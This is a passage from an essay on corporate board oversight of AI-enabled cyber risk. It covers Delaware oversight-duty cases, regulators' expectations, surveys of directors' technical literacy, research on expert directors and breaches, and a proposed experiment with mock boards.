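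A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, directors heard about it only when managers chose to raise it, and they treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim go ahead, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

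The 2022 SolarWinds decision is the closest parallel to a sudden jump in AI hacking ability. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network software, which went to as many as 18,000 customers. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, one of which was briefed on it in February 2019. The shareholders' complaint described neither committee reporting to the full board before the attack became public in December 2020. The judge thought this oversight was poor but dismissed the case because the directors had not broken any law or ignored clear warnings, and criminals had done the damage. The judge doubted that failing to guard against such a business risk could amount to bad faith without a breach of the law. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

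The directors of a company that sold software to thousands of customers could therefore leave cybersecurity off the full board's agenda for about two years without being liable. By comparison, a board that gave an AI capability jump a low rating, or no rating, would face little risk from this kind of lawsuit. Any Delaware ruling on losses from the April 2026 jump is also unlikely to come soon, since the SolarWinds dismissal came 21 months after the attack became public.

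In January 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Delaware court widened the duty of oversight to cover executives as well as directors. Executives have this duty within their own areas, so it would apply to a chief risk officer or a head of security. In September 2025 the court allowed a claim against directors of the bank Regions Financial over overdraft fees. That case involved an alleged violation of consumer law, which fits the pattern that claims succeed when a company has broken a rule and not merely misjudged a danger.

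Regulators and lawmakers are stricter with directors than courts applying the Caremark duty, which require proof of bad faith. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which took over Silicon Valley Bank, sued 17 of the bank's former directors and officers in January 2025 for mismanaging it, and did not need to rely on that duty. An order from state regulators changed the board's paperwork at Equifax, a Georgia company, within months, and nobody had to prove bad faith. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires directors of companies in many important sectors to approve and oversee security measures. As these rules multiply, directors get less protection from arguing that cybersecurity is only a business risk.

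### What directors have reason to write down

Shareholders build these cases from the company's own records, including board minutes, which they can request before they sue. If the minutes don't mention a subject, a judge may treat that as evidence that directors never discussed it. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature limited most such requests to formal documents, mainly minutes and papers given to the board, so emails are now less of a danger and the formal record matters more.

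Directors therefore have a strong reason to record that they discussed the risk, which committee is responsible and when it will report next, but much less reason to record a frank estimate. If the register rates a jump "high" and the board takes no action, a lawyer can present the rating as a warning that the board ignored. A bland entry such as "the committee noted the update on AI and cyber risk" shows that a reporting system exists and reveals nothing else. However, a director who joins the following year can't learn from it why the risk was rated as it was.

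The fear of frank entries is probably exaggerated, at least in Delaware. Judges there give directors wide latitude over decisions made in good faith with reasonable information, even if they turn out badly. The logistics company's minutes could record the 10% estimate, the board's reasons for not buying the network zones yet, and the trigger that would reopen the decision. If criminals then wiped the servers, an investigator could see from the minutes that the directors had made an informed choice and what figures they had at the time.

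The entry becomes dangerous if the board doesn't do what it promised. Equifax's 48-hour rule made its failure easier to describe, and the logistics company would have the same problem if a trigger went off and the board did not respond. Lawyers may therefore advise a board to agree to fewer triggers, and a board with the resources to act on only two of its four should probably take that advice.

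## Whether directors' technical knowledge changes the outcome

A board that records its reasons for a rating must still be able to judge whether those reasons are good. Board literacy is directors' ability to understand and challenge what management tells them about a technology. Supervisors want more of it, and large companies have been recruiting specialist directors, but there is much less evidence that greater literacy or specialist directors improve decisions about risk.

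### What Australia's bank supervisor found

In late 2025 APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees were using AI, and on 30 April 2026 it reported the results in a letter to every firm it regulates (APRA, 2026). It found that many boards were still developing the technical literacy they needed to challenge management about AI. Directors were enthusiastic about AI's benefits for productivity and customer service, but they relied too much on vendors' presentations and paid too little attention to risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

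APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to:

- understand AI well enough to set strategic direction and to challenge and oversee management
- oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with monitoring that also covers outside suppliers, and with clearly defined triggers for acting when something does not work as expected

The letter does not specify how much understanding is enough, but APRA warns that it will take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

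APRA's letter went out 23 days after the Mythos announcement and mentions the model, but APRA had gathered its evidence on boards months earlier, and that evidence mainly concerned firms' own use of AI. A director could learn a lot about errors in a system that processes loan applications and still not know whether criminals can download a model like Mythos Preview.

APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lack the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. The invented logistics company relies on internal audit to decide whether a trigger has been met, so its auditors would need at least enough training to read an AISI test report.

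### How boards rate themselves

Directors describe themselves more favourably. The advisory firm BDO surveyed more than 200 directors of US companies in June and published the results on 19 October. Eighty percent said their board had "a clear governance framework for overseeing AI adoption and cybersecurity ...", and nearly half thought board members need cybersecurity expertise (Geller, 2026, *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*). Directors expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their biggest challenge (Jaeger, 2026, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*).

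These answers are compatible because a framework mostly sets out who reports to whom. A board can have a committee, a policy and a quarterly report even if no director can judge the report's contents. BDO's question also combines two subjects, one of which is the company's own adoption of AI rather than attackers' use of it.

Other surveys asked more directly about knowledge. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors of US public companies. *APAC boards lag on AI & cyber oversight, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a Diligent Institute survey in which 63% of respondents came from Australian-headquartered organisations. *Seven in 10 boards now build cyber into enterprise risk* (Recamara, 2026) describes a survey by the insurance broker Willis. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* gives executives' views.

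| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDO | More than 200 directors of US companies | Whether the board has a clear framework for overseeing AI adoption and cyber risk | 80% said yes |
| PwC | 594 directors of US public companies | Which skills the board as a whole needs to strengthen (up to three choices) | 71% chose AI |
| Diligent Institute | Directors, senior executives and general counsel in Asia-Pacific | Whether the board has the information, expertise and processes to oversee significant risks | 15% were very confident |
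| Willis | Organisations in its survey on directors' liability | Whether the board understands if security spending works | 46% felt that it does |
| S&P 500 disclosure report | Executives | How fluent the board is in AI | 23% said highly, 51% moderately, 25% little or not at all |

Respondents are less confident when asked about understanding than when asked about structure. But none of these surveys tested knowledge, and the wording accounts for some of the differences. PwC's respondents could choose up to three weak skills from a list, which encourages them to name some. Diligent's 15% includes only respondents who were "very confident".

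Executives are useful judges of directors because they hear the questions directors ask, but they may give lower ratings to boards that ask awkward ones. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, 41% of executives rated their board excellent or good overall, up from 29% in 2021.

In PwC's 2026 survey, 55% of directors thought at least one fellow director should be replaced. The share of this group who gave insufficient expertise as a reason rose from 21% a year earlier to 39%, or about a fifth of all directors surveyed. Yet 81% of directors called a candidate's fit with the board's culture very important, and only 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity.

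Directors' attention to AI has grown much faster than their knowledge of it could have. Sikora (2026), in *NACD Quarterly Survey*, reports that in late June 65% of 132 public-company directors put AI among the top issues for their board's next quarter, up from 27% in early 2025. Some of them named Mythos.

### Technical directors and company performance

The best-known evidence linking directors' technical knowledge to company performance comes from the Center for Information Systems Research at MIT. Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* describes studies from 2019 and 2024. For the 2019 study, the team used machine learning to search directors' published biographies for 275 words and phrases that suggest experience with digital technology. It counted a board as "digitally savvy" if at least three directors qualified. About 24% of boards at large US-listed companies met this standard, and their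 companies outperformed industry peers by roughly 30% on several measures.

Companies with one or two digitally savvy directors did no better than the rest. One chair recalled that a single savvy director changed little, two "talked mostly to each other", and with three, digital technology became part of every conversation.

When the team repeated the analysis in 2024 with the same search words, 72% of boards qualified and the advantage had disappeared. The researchers then searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies for 162 new words covering newer technologies, including AI, and 26% of boards qualified. Those boards' companies had an average return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) 10.9 percentage points above their industry, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

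The method measures what companies choose to put in directors' biographies. Changing the search words after the old ones had stopped working also makes it easier to find a link by chance. A list that includes AI may pick out companies that investors were already rewarding for adopting AI. The title of the team's journal article, *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, by Weill, Woerner and Banner, makes a causal claim that these comparisons cannot support.

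Company size is another problem. The savvy companies were worth $15.5 billion more than their industry average, and the others $5.4 billion less. Larger companies tend to have larger boards, which are more likely to include three savvy directors. If every director had the same one-in-five chance of being savvy, a board of eight would have a 20% chance of including at least three, and a board of twelve would have a 44% chance.

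Return on equity is also a poor measure for this purpose because it doesn't show whether a board would have re-rated its intrusion risk after April 2026.

### Expertise and breaches

Research on breaches is closer to the question, but simple comparisons can mislead. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. The link came mainly from young committees and weakened as committees became established.

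A new committee probably does not cause the breaches reported after it is set up. The board may have created it because trouble had already started, or the committee may find and report breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Boeing, for example, had to appoint a director with expertise in aviation safety under the settlement over the 737 MAX crashes (Nili and Shapira, 2023, *Expert Directors*). A researcher who compared boards a year later would find safety expertise at the company that had the crashes, even though the crashes came first.

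The same thing can happen with cybersecurity across many companies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach and 30% of them then appoint a cyber expert, while 5% of the other 900 appoint one for unrelated reasons. Of the 75 companies that now have an expert, 40% have had a recent breach, compared with about 8% of the companies without one, even though the experts had no effect on those breaches.

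Wealth can bias the comparison in the other direction. A rich company can afford both a well-known security specialist for its board and a large security team, and the team may be what keeps intruders out. Statistical controls for size and spending help, but they can't easily account for how worried a board already was when it started recruiting.

There are also few experts to study. Nili and Shapira found that S&P 500 companies added 199 directors with cyber expertise between 2019 and 2022. If each had joined a different company, and 4% of companies normally had a serious breach each year, about eight of the 199 companies would have one in a typical year. If the experts halved the risk, about four would, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

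NACD says in its 2026 handbook that its six oversight principles have been independently validated and shown to improve security budgets and outcomes. Those principles concern what boards do, such as agreeing on a framework and reviewing measurements, so evidence for them would not show that directors need technical knowledge. In the handbook's foreword, the acting head of the US cyber agency CISA tells directors that they "don't have to be technologists".

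### When the other directors defer

Adding an expert could make a board's discussion worse. Nili and Shapira interviewed members of the committees that choose directors and drew on research into group decisions. They warn of "authority bias", in which directors rely too heavily on whoever they regard as the expert and discuss that subject less well as a result. Because qualified people are scarce, they also expect some expert directors to have little time for the company or little understanding of its business. Companies may advertise an expert's appointment without changing how they behave.

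In the logistics company's case, deference to one director could change the rating. Suppose the directors' separate estimates of the chance of a jump have a median of 10%, which puts the blended figure at 5.2% and the row in band four. If a former security chief on the board then says 5% and everyone agrees, the blended figure falls to 4.6% and the row drops to band three. Yet a career in security gives no special insight into the pace of AI research. Writing down estimates beforehand, as suggested for vivid scenarios, would help here.

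*When experts become liabilities*, a study of banks by Almandoz and Tilcsik, gives some support to the worry about experts, though not technical experts. It defines experts as directors who spent most of their careers in the company's own industry. IESE Insight's *Listen to the non-experts* reports that, in the study's data on more than 1,300 US community banks, a bank was more likely to fail if bankers dominated its board. The effect depended on uncertainty, such as rapid growth or an unpredictable market. The Trusted Professional's *Too Many Experts on Board Bad for Business* quotes the researchers as saying that expert overconfidence is "especially severe" in novel or ambiguous conditions.

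A capability jump is novel, but one security specialist among ten directors of a logistics company is not a dominant group, and the specialist knows things the others do not. Almandoz illustrates the danger by comparing a board where five of the ten directors are bankers with one that has two. This is compatible with MIT's threshold of three, since three people may be enough to keep a subject on the agenda but too few to silence the others.

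In *What Boards Get Wrong About Cybersecurity*, Musumeci and Hardy recommend a separate cyber committee with a written charter and at least three directors. One of them should be able to interpret what management says, which they think takes familiarity with risk and business consequences but no technical background. Both work for AlixPartners, a consultancy that advises companies on cybersecurity.

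The directors whom the MIT team interviewed mostly agreed about committees. One estimated that technology strategy took up about 10% of the audit committee's time and 20% of the full board's before the board created a technology committee, and 80% of the new committee's time and 40% of the board's afterwards. This is one person's recollection, and more time need not mean better judgement. Savvy boards were also more likely to have committees on cybersecurity and technology, so the MIT data can't separate the effect of directors' knowledge from that of the committees.

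Outside advisers are the cheapest way for a board to get expertise, since a specialist could review one row of the register in a day or two. The risk, which APRA identified, is that the adviser is also a vendor. A board could pay for the review separately and bar the reviewer from selling the company anything recommended in it.

### The rule that the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the proposed requirement from the final rules it adopted in July 2023. Commenters had persuaded it that managers design and run most of a company's cyber defences, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee this work without specialist knowledge, as they do with other technical subjects. Companies must still describe how the board oversees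 cyber risk and what relevant expertise the responsible managers have.

The SEC was making a judgement about how boards work, without a controlled comparison. Dropping the requirement also left researchers without a consistent record of which boards had experts. Companies still volunteer the information, but they use their own definitions. Nili and Shapira found that the share of companies publishing a grid of directors' skills rose from 14% in 2016 to 66% in 2022. According to the S&P 500 disclosure report, disclosed cyber expertise among directors rose from 15% to 27% between 2021 and 2025, and disclosed AI expertise from 1.5% to 2.7%. Some of the increase may come from longer descriptions of the same directors.

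### What a director needs to know about one row

A director needs four pieces of information to judge an entry on a capability jump. The right-hand column of the table shows how the logistics company might supply them.

| What to find out | An entry that leaves it open | An entry that a director can check |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon | "Unlikely" | 10% chance of a jump between January and December 2027 |
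| The assumption about attackers | "The threat level is elevated" | Few criminals can run a model that reliably completes an intrusion by itself. We expect 0.4 serious attempts a year, of which one in ten would succeed |
| The date of that assumption | "Register reviewed December 2026" | The head of security checked it against published AISI tests on 1 December 2026 |
| What would change it | "We keep this under review" | A downloadable model finishes a simulated network attack in most attempts. We would then re-estimate within 14 days |

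The date is the easiest to get wrong, because a register can have a recent review date and an old assumption. If a board in December approves a row that relies on what attackers could do in April, the assumption is eight months old. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete would have more than tripled since then.

Directors can ask for any of this without knowing how to write an attack, but they need some facts to interpret the answers. A head of security could probably explain in an hour what AISI's test networks leave out and why it matters whether a model can be downloaded.

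Directors' questions are less useful if the answers are wrong. Equifax's staff could have truthfully told directors that two teams had scanned for the Struts flaw and found nothing, although the flaw was there. A specialist director might doubt that only one serious attempt in ten would succeed against old warehouse software. Other directors can ask for evidence, such as results from testers hired to try to break in. If the testers succeeded three times in ten, the company's expected intrusions would rise from 0.04 to 0.12 a year, assuming real attackers are as skilled as the testers.

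### An experiment that could settle it

A good experiment would assign technical expertise to boards at random. Researchers could put working directors into mock boards of five and give every board the same papers, including a risk register with planted errors. One row might rely on an eight-month-old assumption about attackers. Another might present a result from an undefended test network as the company's own odds, and a third might repeat a vendor's claim about its own product. Some rows should be sound, so that boards get no credit for doubting everything.

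The researchers would compare five kinds of board: generalists alone, generalists given the four questions above, generalists who can call an outside adviser, a board with one security specialist, and a board with three. Each director would write down an estimate before and after the discussion. To measure deference directly, the researchers would secretly ask a specialist on some boards to endorse a wrong figure, then count how often the other directors objected.

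If 30% of generalist boards spotted an error and some form of help raised that share to 50%, the study would need about 90 boards of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 2,250 directors, nearly four times PwC's sample but under a tenth of NACD's membership of more than 24,000. If help raised the share to 70%, about 21 boards of each kind, or 525 directors, would be enough.

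Mock boards would show whether technical knowledge helps directors find errors, but not whether it prevents losses. Researchers can't assign real directors to companies at random, but an insurer could offer a randomly chosen half of its customers a free outside technical adviser for the board and compare claims afterwards. Detecting a fall in serious breaches from 4% to 2% a year would take roughly 1,140 companies in each group for a year, or fewer companies for longer.
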